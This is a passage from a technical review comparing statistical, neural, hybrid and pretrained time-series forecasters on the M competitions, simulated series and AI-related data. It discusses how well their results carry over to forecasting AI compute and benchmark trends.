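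ARIMA is a family of statistical models that forecast from past values and past errors, and WaveNet is a network first designed to generate audio. On yearly series, the 200 networks had an error 10% lower than Theta's but only 4% lower than optimized Theta's. Network design also mattered a lot, since WaveNet did worse than repeating the last value. M3's outcomes had been public since 2000, so this was a weaker test than a live competition.

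The networks did better relative to the statistical methods at longer horizons. On the 1,045 monthly series, the error of the combined networks was 8% higher than that of the combined statistical methods at one month and 8% lower at 18 months. Makridakis and colleagues suspected that this came from the training target, because forecasters usually fit statistical methods to minimize errors one step ahead, while these networks were trained to forecast the whole period. When they fitted an ordinary exponential smoothing model both ways, minimizing errors over all 18 months made its forecasts worse at short horizons and better at long ones. Simple methods may therefore be able to gain some of the long-range advantage too.

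The networks also needed more than 14 days of computing time for training and forecasting on the 1,045 series, compared with 78 minutes for the two statistical methods. The 14 days do not include the time spent choosing the networks' settings.

### M4: a hybrid wins and pure machine learning loses

M4 ran from January to May 2018. It compared statistical and machine-learning methods on 100,000 real series, according to the M Open Forecasting Center's *M4 competition*. Monthly series made up 48% of these, quarterly 24% and yearly 23%. The rest were weekly, daily or hourly.

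M4's main benchmark, Comb, was the average of three exponential smoothing forecasts, one with no trend, one with a full trend and one with a damped trend. *The M4 Competition* (2018), the organizers' first report, found that the winner, Smyl's hybrid ES-RNN, had an sMAPE close to 10% lower than Comb's. None of the six entries that used only machine learning beat Comb, and only one beat Naive2.

Combinations of forecasting methods made up 12 of the competition's 17 most accurate entries, and most of these combined statistical methods. Averaging helps because different methods make partly different errors. If one forecast is 10 too high and another is 6 too low, their average is 2 too high.

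FFORMA, which finished second, used machine learning to weight each method. A model trained on many other series chose the weights from features of the series being forecast, such as the strength of its trend. The third-placed entry, described in *Weighted Ensemble of Statistical Models* (Pawlikowski and Chorowska, 2018), sorted series by trend and seasonality, gave each class its own set of statistical methods and chose the weights separately for each series.

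A combination can do well without learned weights. Ebrahim and colleagues later scored several methods on 1,000 of M4's monthly series. A combination of exponential smoothing, ARIMA and an optimized Theta had an OWA of 0.867, compared with 0.926 for Theta alone and 0.878 for M4's ninth-place entry.

### The yearly series

M4's yearly series are the closest match to AI trends because they have no seasonality, many are short, and entrants had to forecast them six years ahead. *FFORMPP* (2019), which proposes another way to combine forecasts, lists the MASE of the leading entries and of standard methods.

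| Method | Yearly series | Monthly series |
|---|---|---|
| ES-RNN (1st) | 2.98 | 0.88 |
| FFORMA (2nd) | 3.06 | 0.89 |
| Random walk with drift | 3.07 | 1.18 |
| Pawlikowski and Chorowska (3rd) | 3.13 | 0.91 |
| Theta | 3.37 | 0.97 |
| ARIMA | 3.40 | 0.93 |
| Exponential smoothing, form chosen automatically | 3.44 | 0.95 |
| Random walk without drift | 3.97 | 1.21 |
| Neural network | 4.06 | 1.14 |

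On yearly data, the random walk with drift was almost as accurate as FFORMA and slightly better than the third-placed entry. ES-RNN's error was 12% lower than Theta's but only 3% lower than that of the random walk with drift. On monthly data, ES-RNN's error was 25% lower than the random walk's, probably in large part because the random walk ignores seasons. Much of ES-RNN's overall success therefore came from modelling seasonality, which AI trends don't have.

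These results don't list damped trend as a separate method. Automatic exponential smoothing can use a damped trend when the data support one, but its error was 12% higher than that of the random walk with drift. On these series, continuing the average past growth worked better than more elaborate ways of estimating the trend.

A 3% difference across 23,000 series is less certain than it would be if the series were independent. Almost half of them end in 2008 or 2009, so a large share of the forecasts covered the same years after the financial crisis. A method that happened to suit those years would have done better on thousands of series at once.

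The random walk in this comparison also differs from the log-linear version that AI forecasters use. *FFORMPP* describes no logarithmic transformation, so the drift was probably a constant amount per year instead of a constant percentage. This makes little difference for a series that grows by 3% per year, where constant amounts give 18% growth over six years and constant percentages give 19%. For a series that runs from 1 to 625 in fivefold steps, the constant-amount forecast for the next year is 781, while the log-linear forecast is 3,125. M4's yearly results support extrapolating average growth, but they can't show that the growth should be exponential.

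### Prediction intervals in M4

The hybrid's advantage in M4 extended to prediction intervals. The organizers asked for 95% intervals, ranked them by the interval score, and reported how far each method's coverage was from 95%. According to *The M4 Competition*, the two most accurate methods, ES-RNN and FFORMA, also specified their intervals correctly. In an INSEAD article, Makridakis and Smyl write that they knew of no earlier methods that had done so, and that forecasting methods usually underestimate uncertainty considerably.

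However, coverage can be correct across the whole collection but wrong in parts of it. If the yearly intervals contained only 88% of outcomes and the others contained 97%, the average over all the series would still be about 95%. A method with 95% coverage in M4 therefore may not have 95% coverage on a frontier series.

### Retail sales and stock returns in M5 and M6

In M5, held in 2020, entrants forecast 42,840 series of daily Walmart sales 28 days ahead. Fewer than a tenth of the teams beat the best exponential smoothing benchmark. The winner beat it by a wide margin with gradient-boosted decision trees trained across many series. These trees are machine-learning models but not neural networks.

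The M5 sales data resemble AI data in that products in the same store share influences such as holidays, much as AI benchmarks share the influence of new models. M5 also supplied prices and promotions, which could help explain sales as compute might help explain capability. But daily sales mostly fluctuate around a level, repeat weekly patterns and often include zeros, so they provide little evidence about several years of rapid growth.

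In M6, which began in 2022, entrants forecast how 100 stocks and funds would rank by return over each four-week period. It ran live for a full year, so nobody knew the outcomes in advance. Most teams did worse than a benchmark that gave every rank group the same probability. AI forecasts also have to be made before the outcomes exist, but AI capabilities have had a strong trend, while returns have almost no predictable one. *The future of forecasting competitions* (2021), a review of competition design, notes that past competitions leave gaps in the kinds of forecasting they test. No M competition has focused on frontier series.

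### The dispute over long-horizon benchmarks

Machine-learning researchers have mostly used a different set of tests, in which a model forecasts hundreds of steps ahead on very long series. Many of the models are transformers, networks built around attention layers. *Seeking SOTA* (Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2026) examines nine datasets that became standard after about 2021. The datasets cover electrical transformers, electricity use, road traffic, weather, exchange rates and flu-like illness.

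In 2022, Zeng and colleagues tested very simple linear models on these datasets. Each forecast was a weighted sum of past values:

ŷ(*T*+*h*) = *w*₀*y*(*T*) + *w*₁*y*(*T*−1) + *w*₂*y*(*T*−2) + …

with a separate set of weights for each horizon *h*. As Saqur and colleagues report, these models beat the leading transformers on all nine datasets, often by a large margin. Zeng and colleagues argued that attention is poorly suited to time series because it does not by itself keep track of the order of its inputs. Designers can add information about position, but in their view this only partly solves the problem.

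Saqur and colleagues also blame the benchmarks. Most of the series have strong daily, weekly or yearly cycles that continue from the training data into the test data. With hourly data, a linear model can repeat yesterday's pattern by putting all its weight on the value 24 hours earlier. A later model with fewer than 1,000 parameters separated out the repeating pattern and was also competitive with much larger networks. So success on these datasets may mostly show that a method can learn repeating cycles.

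In 2023, Nie and colleagues reported that PatchTST, a transformer that reads groups of consecutive values, had lower errors than the linear models on most of the same benchmarks, so the results don't show that transformers always forecast worse. But lower errors on periodic data don't show that a model can forecast a trend without cycles. Saqur and colleagues want researchers to add series with sudden breaks and changing volatility to the benchmarks, and to compare every new network with simple methods that suit the data.

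The linear models are relevant to AI trends because they can continue a straight line exactly. For example, with weights of 2 on the latest value and −1 on the one before, the logarithms 2.1 and 2.8 give a forecast of 3.5. However, the models in these tests learned their weights from long records. The shortest dataset has 966 weekly observations of seven variables, while a yearly record of AI compute since 2020 has about seven observations of one variable.

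Saqur and colleagues also criticize average scores. They imagine a contest in running, cricket, soccer and chess that an all-rounder wins despite being worse than the specialist in each. Similarly, a method can have the best average score on a benchmark without being the best choice for any one kind of series. The random walk with drift was a specialist in M4, close to the best on yearly data but very poor on hourly data.

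### Did learning across many series produce the gain?

The best methods in M4 are usually thought to have done well because they learned from many series at once. ES-RNN shared its network across series, and FFORMA learned its weights from them. *Forecasting* reports that machine-learning methods fitted to each series separately did poorly against Theta, damped exponential smoothing and simple averages.

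*FFORMPP* provides a more direct test because it varied the number of training series. Its method uses a flexible regression to predict which forecasting methods will do well on a series. Trained on the M1 and M3 series alone, which include 826 yearly series, the method had a MASE of 3.44 on M4's yearly data. Adding 10,000 simulated yearly series reduced the error to 3.07, which only equaled that of the random walk with drift. A simpler regression had an error of 3.38 with or without the simulated series, so the extra series helped only the flexible model, which had more to estimate.

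Tests of neural networks on collections of different sizes show a similar but less regular pattern. *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* compared exponential smoothing and ARIMA with 16 neural forecasters, made by combining four network types with four multi-step strategies. The table gives the errors on yearly data as a fraction of the error from repeating the last value.

| Yearly collection | Neural forecasters that beat both statistical methods | Best neural forecaster | Exponential smoothing | ARIMA |
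|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 (23,000 series) | 16 of 16 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| M1 (181 series) | 4 of 16 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Tourism | 0 of 16 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.02 |

Most of the networks also beat both statistical methods on M3's 645 yearly series. Several hundred series can therefore be enough, at least when they resemble the ones to be forecast. The tourism result may have another cause, since *Forecasting* notes that naive forecasts were already very good on yearly tourism data.

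This comparison did not include the random walk with drift. In *FFORMPP*'s results for M4, that method's error was 0.77 times that of repeating the last value, which would place it among the neural forecasters. The results are only roughly comparable because the two studies used different error measures and test periods. The networks clearly beat exponential smoothing on M4, but their lead over the random walk with drift might have been much smaller.

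Learning across series doesn't by itself guarantee accurate forecasts. Makridakis and colleagues trained one linear regression across the M3 series. On yearly data its sMAPE was 16.72, slightly better than Theta's 16.97, but on quarterly data it was 17.52, far worse than Naive2's 9.95. The shared linear model could describe simple yearly trends but couldn't adapt to each series' seasonal pattern. ES-RNN avoided this problem by using separate smoothing coefficients for each series.

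Other features of ES-RNN may have contributed to its win. It trained on all the forecast horizons together, averaged many networks and adjusted its loss function to correct a bias. To isolate the effect of learning across series, researchers would have to train the same hybrid on one series at a time with everything else fixed, a comparison M4 didn't include.

Training across series can also give a method an advantage it would not have in real use. M4's series end at different dates, so if one ends in 2008 and another in 2015, the later one may contain information about a recession that happened after the first one ended. A network trained on both could use that information to forecast the first series, which a method fitted to each series alone could not do. *FFORMPP* cites evidence of a related problem in the daily data, where some series were different segments of the same original series.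 The entrants did not know the dates when they submitted their forecasts, so such an advantage does not imply cheating.

M4 shows that a hybrid can beat simple methods when it has thousands of series to learn from, but it does not show that the same hybrid would win if trained only on a short record of AI compute. The nearest evidence on that question comes from *FFORMPP*'s comparison, which includes a standard neural network fitted to each series separately. On yearly data, the network's error was 2% higher than that of a no-change forecast and 32% higher than that of the random walk with drift.

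## Do pretrained forecasters do better on short or trending series?

A pretrained forecaster has learned from many other series, so it could help most on the shortest series. Researchers have tested such models on weather, electricity, web traffic, economic and simulated data, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI trends.

### Results on public benchmarks

Developers usually compare pretrained forecasters on public benchmarks that combine many datasets. The widely used GIFT-Eval has 97 tasks. Chen and Wang explain that its results can be summarized by dividing a method's pinball loss on each task by that of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier, and averaging the ratios. Pretrained models do well on standard benchmarks like this, according to *TS-ICL* (Le Naour, Nabil and Petralia, 2026). Rankings also agree closely across benchmarks. *LiveHouse-TS*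 (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon's Chronos-2 came first among the pretrained models compared on GIFT-Eval and on two newer benchmarks, fev-bench and TIME.

These three benchmarks use fixed sets of past data. In LiveHouse-TS, models have to forecast before the outcomes exist. Wen and colleagues compared eight pretrained models with four statistical methods (ARIMA, exponential smoothing, a moving average and a seasonal naive forecast) on ten series over about a month in mid-2026. TimesFM-2.5, Google's predecessor to TimesFM-3, had the best average rank on root mean square error. It beat all four statistical methods on eight of the ten series and lost to at least one of them on wave heights and on temperatures at San Francisco's airport.

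One of TimesFM-2.5's largest advantages was on daily views of a Wikipedia article. Given only 30 days of history, it forecast the next seven days with about a third of the best statistical method's error. A pretrained model can therefore do well with few observations, although page views often follow a weekly pattern that it could have learned from other series.

The ten series are very different from yearly trends. Nine have at least one observation per hour and the other is daily. The models received 30 to 336 past observations, covering one to 30 days, and forecast six hours to a week ahead. The LiveHouse-TS collection also includes China's yearly GDP, the closest match to an AI trend, with 40 years of history and a five-year forecast. Wen and colleagues left it and six other series out of the results because of gaps in data collection.

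Wen and colleagues conclude that pretrained models consistently outperform statistical ones, but their results include exceptions. The pretrained model Toto-1.0 ranked last on root mean square error. TimesFM-2.5, also pretrained, ranked below ARIMA, a statistical model, on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the accuracy of the whole predicted distribution (lower is better).

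The CRPS results also look inconsistent. Chronos-2 and the older Chronos-Bolt both had a typical error of about 1% on Bitcoin prices, but Chronos-2 scored 0.112 and Chronos-Bolt scored 0.010. TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and all four statistical methods also scored around 0.1. Unless all seven methods gave extremely wide intervals, Wen and colleagues may have scored the two groups on different scales or over different periods. TimesFM-2.5 is in the same group as the statistical methods, so its advantage in point forecasts is better evidence than the CRPS comparison.

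### A test on stock prices

A steadily rising series is a closer match to AI data. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) tested six pretrained models on vehicle counts recorded every second, hourly electricity load in Poland, and daily prices of a fund that tracks the S&P 500. On the electricity data, which have strong cycles, the best pretrained models had errors of about 4% at 12 hours, compared with 14% for ARIMA.

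The fund's price rose from 1993 to 2025 but had no comparable cycle. One day ahead, the random walk with drift had an error of 0.79% and TiRex, the best pretrained model, 0.80%. At 252 trading days, about a year, TiRex had an error of 8.3% and Chronos-2 8.6%, compared with 9.7% for both ARIMA and the random walk with drift.

The one-year comparison is weaker than it looks, because the test design allows only about 31 separate one-year forecasts and the models' training data may have included past stock prices. The random walk's drift was also estimated from at most 312 days of history in each forecast. By the Farmer-Lafond formula, so short a window makes the typical error a year ahead about 35% larger than if the drift were known. A longer history might therefore have removed TiRex's 14% advantage. Michael and colleagues also say they estimated the drift from past variance, whereas the standard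 method uses the average past change.

### Weak baselines and contaminated tests

The statistician Rob Hyndman considers poor statistical baselines the biggest problem in research on pretrained forecasters. His *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (2026) cites a 2024 article by Christoph Bergmeir, who found that papers often compare pretrained models with badly tuned statistical methods. Many papers also compare them with a single statistical method instead of the combinations that do well in forecasting competitions.

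GIFT-Eval has a related problem. Chen and Wang report that when a statistical method exceeds the time limit, the benchmark replaces its result with the seasonal naive forecast's. The published files don't identify the tasks where this happened. On a series without seasons that grows fivefold per year, the naive forecast would be five times too low after one year and 25 times too low after two, so almost any method that continued the trend would look good by comparison.

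The second problem is contamination, where a model's training data include the data later used to test it. Hyndman cites a 2025 study by Meyer and colleagues, who examined 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained models. Only about 6% of the datasets, or roughly 24, had never appeared in any of the models' training data, so very few can fairly test all the models. Each of the others had appeared in at least one model's training data, but not necessarily in every model's. Ebrahim and colleagues add that, in the same study, an overlap of just 0.1% could change a model's average percentage error by 8 to 29 percentage points.

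Developers decide whether to report contamination. All three pretrained models in Chen and Wang's comparison come with a declaration that no test data leaked into training, but nobody has independently audited their full training data. Moirai-2.0's training data included earlier parts of GIFT-Eval series. Those parts don't contain the test values, but training on them makes the test easier than forecasting an entirely new series.

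Removing the test series from the training data does not always prevent leakage. Hyndman points out that information can also leak through shared shocks such as the COVID-19 pandemic, much as later M4 series could reveal a recession that affected earlier ones.

### Simulated series that no model had seen

Ebrahim and colleagues avoided both kinds of leakage by generating new data. From each of nine known processes, they generated 200 series at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 points), or 7,200 series in total. Three of the processes fluctuate around a fixed level. The others are a trend with drift, two seasonal patterns, a sudden jump, logistic growth, and sporadic demand with many zeros. The researchers settled on the main comparison in September 2026, before producing any forecasts.

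TimesFM-3 and five statistical methods forecast the next 12 points of every series. The statistical methods were Theta, exponential smoothing, AutoARIMA (which chooses the form of an ARIMA model automatically), the average of these three, and a seasonal naive forecast. TimesFM-3 had the lowest error in 16 of the 36 combinations of process and length, and AutoARIMA in 10. In direct comparisons, 11 significant differences favored TimesFM-3 and 9 favored AutoARIMA.

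TimesFM-3 was more notable for avoiding large errors. For every combination of process and series length, its average error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method. Each statistical method had at least 2.2 times the best method's error in at least one combination. AutoARIMA did so on seasonal data with only 24 points, because two yearly cycles were too few for it to estimate a seasonal pattern.

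On the seven processes without seasonality, which are more relevant to AI trends, TimesFM-3's largest ratio was 1.17 and AutoARIMA's was 1.62. Both occurred on logistic growth with 96 points.

The other four pretrained models in the study were not this robust. Their largest ratios ranged from 2.18 to 3.06, about as bad as AutoARIMA's or worse. The test series were new, but some of the artificial series in TimesFM-3's training data may come from similar processes, which may have given it an advantage that the design couldn't remove.

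### The process with drift

One of the nine processes is a random walk with drift in which part of each shock carries over into later steps. It has the same form as the model often used for the logarithm of AI compute. The table gives the MASE over 12 steps.

| Points of history | No change | Theta | Exponential smoothing | AutoARIMA | Average of the last three | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
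| 24 | 4.41 | 4.48 | 4.89 | 5.28 | 4.66 | 4.66 |
| 48 | 4.25 | 4.18 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 4.31 | 4.27 |
| 96 | 4.13 | 4.14 | 3.94 | 3.94 | 3.87 | 4.02 |
| 200 | 4.51 | 4.43 | 4.28 | 4.20 | 4.20 | 4.30 |

TimesFM-3's error was 2% to 6% higher than the best method's at every series length. On the shortest series, its error was 12% lower than AutoARIMA's, but a forecast of no change did better than both.

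The no-change forecast did well because the drift in the simulation is weak. It adds 3.6 over 12 steps, while the accumulated shocks have a standard deviation of about 16. In the earlier example for training compute, growth over five years is 3.5 orders of magnitude and the accumulated shocks have a standard deviation of 0.78. A no-change forecast would be far too low there, so these rankings may not hold for a trend as strong as the one in AI compute.

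AutoARIMA did poorly on short series largely because it had to choose the form of the model. On 24-point series from the drift process and two of the others, this choice raised its error by 10% to 14%. When Ebrahim and colleagues gave an ARIMA model the correct form and left it only the parameters to estimate, it beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of 16 combinations. Using a random walk with drift also fixes the form in advance, which helps only if that form is right.

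Every method's intervals were too narrow on this process. TimesFM-3's 80% intervals contained about 70% of outcomes, its lowest coverage on any of the nine processes. AutoARIMA's intervals contained about 71%, and exponential smoothing's contained 62%. Pretraining therefore did not prevent intervals from being too narrow when shocks accumulate.

### Logistic growth

The logistic process resembles a benchmark whose scores level off near a maximum. It rises from 20 toward 200, and the forecasts begin after the steepest part of the curve. The simulation's longer series are also further along the curve when the forecast begins. The table's second column gives the approximate share of the total rise completed by then, calculated from the process's parameters, and the other columns give the MASE.

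| Points of history | Share of rise completed | No change | Theta | AutoARIMA | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 55% | 5.42 | 3.18 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| 48 | 72% | 4.24 | 2.26 | 1.08 | 0.75 |
| 96 | 92% | 1.66 | 0.82 | 1.33 | 0.96 |
| 200 | over 99% | 0.92 | 1.30 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

TimesFM-3 was clearly the best with 48 points, when the curve had begun to bend but still had over a quarter of its rise left. Its error was 30% lower than AutoARIMA's, which suggests it detected the slowdown better. With 24 points, the curve was still almost straight, and AutoARIMA was slightly better. Theta had the lowest error with 96 points, probably because it reduces the slope, which suited a curve that was nearly flat. By 200 points, growth had almost stopped and a no-change forecast was enough.

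These results depend on the exact shape of the curve. When Ebrahim and colleagues drew the parameters at random, TimesFM-3's largest ratio to the best method rose from 1.31 to between 1.49 and 1.56, depending on whether they also added outliers or more extreme shocks. The largest ratio always came from logistic growth with 96 points, although TimesFM-3 also had one of its clearest wins on saturating growth.

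None of the statistical methods in the study fit a logistic curve directly, though AI forecasters already fit such S-shaped curves to benchmark scores. The study therefore compares TimesFM-3 with general-purpose methods but doesn't show how it performs against those curves.

### A forecast decline on a flat plateau

Ebrahim and colleagues repeated the simulation with 48-step forecasts, using TimesFM-3, TimesFM-2.5, Chronos-2 and the statistical methods. TimesFM-3 lost its advantage in the second half of the forecast. Over steps 25 to 48, with logistic growth excluded, its largest ratio to the best method was 1.80, compared with 1.41 for AutoARIMA. TimesFM-3 was still slightly closer to the best method in the typical case.

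The largest failure was on the logistic series with 200 points, which had already leveled off near 200 and stayed there. All three pretrained models forecast a decline. By step 48, their average forecasts were 146 for Chronos-2, 128 for TimesFM-3 and 98 for TimesFM-2.5. TimesFM-3's MASE over the 48 steps was 8.37, compared with 2.51 for AutoARIMA and 1.11 for a no-change forecast.

Ebrahim and colleagues could not establish why this happened. It may be because many series in the training data fall after a long rise, as interest in a search term often does. A frontier series cannot fall, so a forecaster could correct this error by keeping the forecast at or above the current record. But the same tendency might also make forecasts too low while the record is still rising, and that would be harder to notice.

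### Coverage at longer horizons

Ebrahim and colleagues ran the 48-step test partly because of a 2026 study by Adler and colleagues, which tested five pretrained models on six public datasets and found that their calibration errors grew with forecast length. In the simulation, the coverage of 80% intervals also fell for the pretrained models, though not for every statistical method.

| Method | Steps 1–12 | Steps 13–24 | Steps 25–48 |
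|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 78.8% | 77.4% | 76.0% |
| Chronos-2 | 78.7% | 76.2% | 76.1% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 78.1% | 73.4% | 70.7% |
| AutoARIMA | 76.0% | 73.9% | 72.0% |
| Exponential smoothing | 77.9% | 79.0% | 78.4% |
| Average of Theta, exponential smoothing and AutoARIMA | 78.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |

TimesFM-3's coverage fell by about 3 percentage points and AutoARIMA's by 4, so the decline is not specific to pretrained models. The averages also hide large differences between processes. In the 12-step test, exponential smoothing's intervals contained 62% of outcomes on the process with drift and 99% on the one with a sudden jump. Its steady average coverage of about 78% therefore doesn't guarantee similar coverage on a trending series.

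Michael and colleagues found a much larger decline on real data. For vehicle counts, TimesFM and Moirai-2.0 were almost perfectly calibrated when forecasting 10 seconds ahead. Their calibration errors when forecasting the next 1,800 seconds imply that their 80% intervals contained only about 7% and 24% of outcomes, respectively. The intervals from TiRex and Chronos-2 stayed within 6 percentage points of the intended coverage at every horizon. On stock prices, TimesFM and Moirai-2.0 again became overconfident as the horizon grew, while TiRex and Chronos-2 stayed the best calibrated.

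Michael and colleagues attribute the failures to recursive forecasting. They tested a recursive version of TimesFM. TimesFM-3 isn't recursive, which may partly explain its smaller decline in the simulation, but the tests used different data, so comparing them can't confirm this. Good coverage at short horizons is still poor evidence that a model's intervals will have good coverage over several years.

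### Real series cut to 24 points

To test short histories on real data, Ebrahim and colleagues took 1,000 of M4's monthly series and gave each method only the last 24 or 48 observations. They compared the forecasts for the next 18 months with those based on the full history, which had a median length of 281 months. The table gives the MASE.

| Method | Last 24 | Last 48 | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
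| TiRex | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.05 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.05 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.09 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Average of Theta, exponential smoothing and AutoARIMA | 1.10 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 1.16 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.18 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

With 24 points, TiRex's error was 6% lower than the statistical average's, and TimesFM-3's was 5% lower. Ebrahim and colleagues did not test whether these differences were statistically significant. With 48 points, the advantage disappeared.

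This is the most direct evidence that pretrained models help on short series, but much of the benefit may come from seasonality. Twenty-four months contain only two yearly cycles, so the statistical methods could hardly estimate a seasonal pattern, while the pretrained models had already been trained on many such patterns. Forecasting a short AI series doesn't require estimating a seasonal pattern.

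The simulation can separate the two effects. With 24 points and no seasonality, TimesFM-3 had a lower error than every statistical method on the three processes that fluctuate around a fixed level and on the one with sporadic demand. But on the three processes whose level changes (drift, a jump and logistic growth), which are the most like AI data, its error was 5% to 6% higher than the best statistical method's. However, the best statistical method was different for each of these three, and a forecaster would not have known in advance which to choose.

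Contamination could also have affected the M4 results. The original Chronos models trained on M4's monthly series, without the final 18 months. TimesFM-3's documented training data exclude M4's monthly series, but its artificial training series are undocumented. On the same 1,000 series with full histories, TimesFM-3 roughly matched the entries ranked fifth to seventh in the 2018 competition and did worse than the top four.

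### Economic data from 2025 and 2026

Ebrahim and colleagues also used data that didn't exist when TimesFM-3's developers assembled its documented training data. They took 101 monthly US economic series, gave each method the 20 years to December 2024, and forecast January 2025 to June 2026. Most of these series have a trend, which makes the test more relevant than one on weather or traffic.

AutoARIMA had the lowest average MASE, at 0.54. TiRex and the statistical average both had 0.56, and TimesFM-3 had 0.61. Among the statistical methods, TimesFM-3 differed significantly only from the seasonal naive forecast, which it beat. All 101 series cover the same 18 months of one economy, so the tests are far from independent.

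A few large errors raised TimesFM-3's average. On some series, it extended a recent movement much further than the series actually went. For example, it forecast that the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates would continue for longer than they did. Its median MASE, which such cases hardly affect, was 0.43, close to AutoARIMA's 0.41.

The result suggests that pretrained models' advantage on live weather and web data doesn't carry over to trending economic data, at least when the history is long. The two tests also differ in their models and baselines, so the type of data may not be the only reason. No pretrained model has yet been tested in a comparable way on new data with both a strong trend and a short history.

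### Yearly and irregular data

None of the scored results from LiveHouse-TS, Michael and colleagues or Ebrahim and colleagues use yearly data. The real series range from one observation per second to one per month. The simulated processes without seasons have no fixed time unit, so 24 points could represent 24 years or six years of quarterly data. If the points are quarterly, the 12-step results cover three years ahead, and the impossible declines appear in forecasts of up to 12 years. AI compute has about seven yearly observations, less than a third of the shortest simulated history.

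AI models are also released at irregular intervals, and Le Naour and colleagues list TiRex, Toto, TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 among the forecasting models that do not support irregularly spaced observations. To use one of them, a forecaster would first have to convert the releases into a regular series, for example by recording the best result so far at the end of each quarter. Quarters without a new record would repeat the previous value, and the model might treat a gap between releases as a pause in progress.

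Some pretrained models accept the date of each observation as an input. They include TabPFN-TS and TabICLv2-TS, which researchers adapted from models for ordinary data tables, and TS-ICL, which Le Naour and colleagues developed. In one test, Le Naour and colleagues removed either at least half the points or whole days from four-week windows of data and had TS-ICL fill the gaps. Its average error was 17% lower than TabICLv2-TS's.

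Filling gaps is easier than extending a trend because the model can usually use values on both sides of the gap. That test also used regular records with points removed, not events that happen at irregular times. The shortest series in TS-ICL's training data had about 100 observations, roughly four times as many as the 26 AI systems in Fithian's analysis of METR's time horizons.

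## Do the competition results carry over to AI compute and benchmark data?

No published study appears to have compared neural, hybrid or pretrained forecasters with a log-linear trend on frontier training compute, a capability index or algorithmic efficiency. The closest evidence comes from two late-2026 studies, which forecast the benchmark scores of fixed AI models and the progress of individual training runs.

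### Two tests on AI data

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, sorted the questions in 12 benchmarks by date, for example patents by grant year. A language model's scores on successive years' questions then form a time series, even though the model doesn't change. They did this for 19 open-source models and forecast each score from the earlier ones, one year or one month ahead. They repeated the monthly test with 28 models on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark with problems from May 2023 to April 2025. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

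| Method | Yearly scores | Monthly scores | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.49 |
| Linear trend | 2.76 | 1.53 | 8.54 |
| Damped trend | 2.36 | 1.39 | 8.72 |
| ARIMA | 2.27 | 1.43 | 10.30 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 | 9.07 |
| Last value | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.51 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.84 |

The pretrained Chronos-2 was the most accurate method on the yearly and monthly scores, but its error was only 3% lower than the best simple method's. On LiveCodeBench, repeating the last value was slightly better. Such small differences are weak evidence because all the models answered the same questions, so their errors are related.

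The linear trend's error on yearly scores was 42% higher than Chronos-2's. This is weak evidence about frontier series, because there is no reason to expect a fixed model's scores to improve steadily from year to year. Frontier series have grown strongly, so a trend line can capture growth that repeating the last value would miss. Thomas and colleagues also forecast only one step ahead, while AI forecasters usually want to forecast several years ahead.

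*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer forecasts, using records of training runs. Developers track a run by its loss, which measures the model's prediction errors and usually falls quickly at first and then slowly. In reinforcement learning they track the reward instead, which is noisier and usually rises. Each forecaster saw the first 20% of a run (ten values for the loss curves) and predicted the rest. The table gives the typical error as a fraction of the error from repeating the last observed value.

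| Method | Loss curves | Reward curves |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, shown only the numbers | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| LC-PFN | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Power law | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.46 | 1.39 |

On loss curves, a power law with three parameters easily beat both pretrained forecasters, Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5. Zhao and colleagues interpolated the ten input values to 91 points for Chronos-2, because ten do not fill one patch of either model's input, but gave TimesFM-2.5 the original ten. LC-PFN, which is also a neural network, did beat the power law. It had learned the right kind of shape from training on artificial learning curves that level off. Claude Opus 5, a general language model, did even better, perhaps because its training data include many descriptions of training runs.

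Frontier compute has a different shape, since its growth has not leveled off. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three pretrained forecasters, Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto, on simple artificial series. All three underestimated exponential growth. Further training on exponential series more than halved some of Chronos-2's error measures, so the architecture can represent such growth. Chronos-2 did well on straight lines even before this training, which suggests giving it the logarithm of compute instead of the raw values.

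### How records create flat stretches and jumps

A frontier series contains only records, so it can grow unevenly even when the underlying trend is steady. Suppose the trend in new models' size rises by 0.2 powers of ten per quarter, but individual models are somewhat larger or smaller than the trend. All values in the table are powers of ten relative to the first model.

| Quarter | Underlying trend | Largest new model | Record so far | Step in the record |
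|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

The record's average step is 0.2, the same as the trend's, but no single step is close to 0.2. After an unusually large model, the record stays flat until the trend catches up, so small steps tend to follow a large one. A random walk with drift assumes instead that each shock is independent and permanent.

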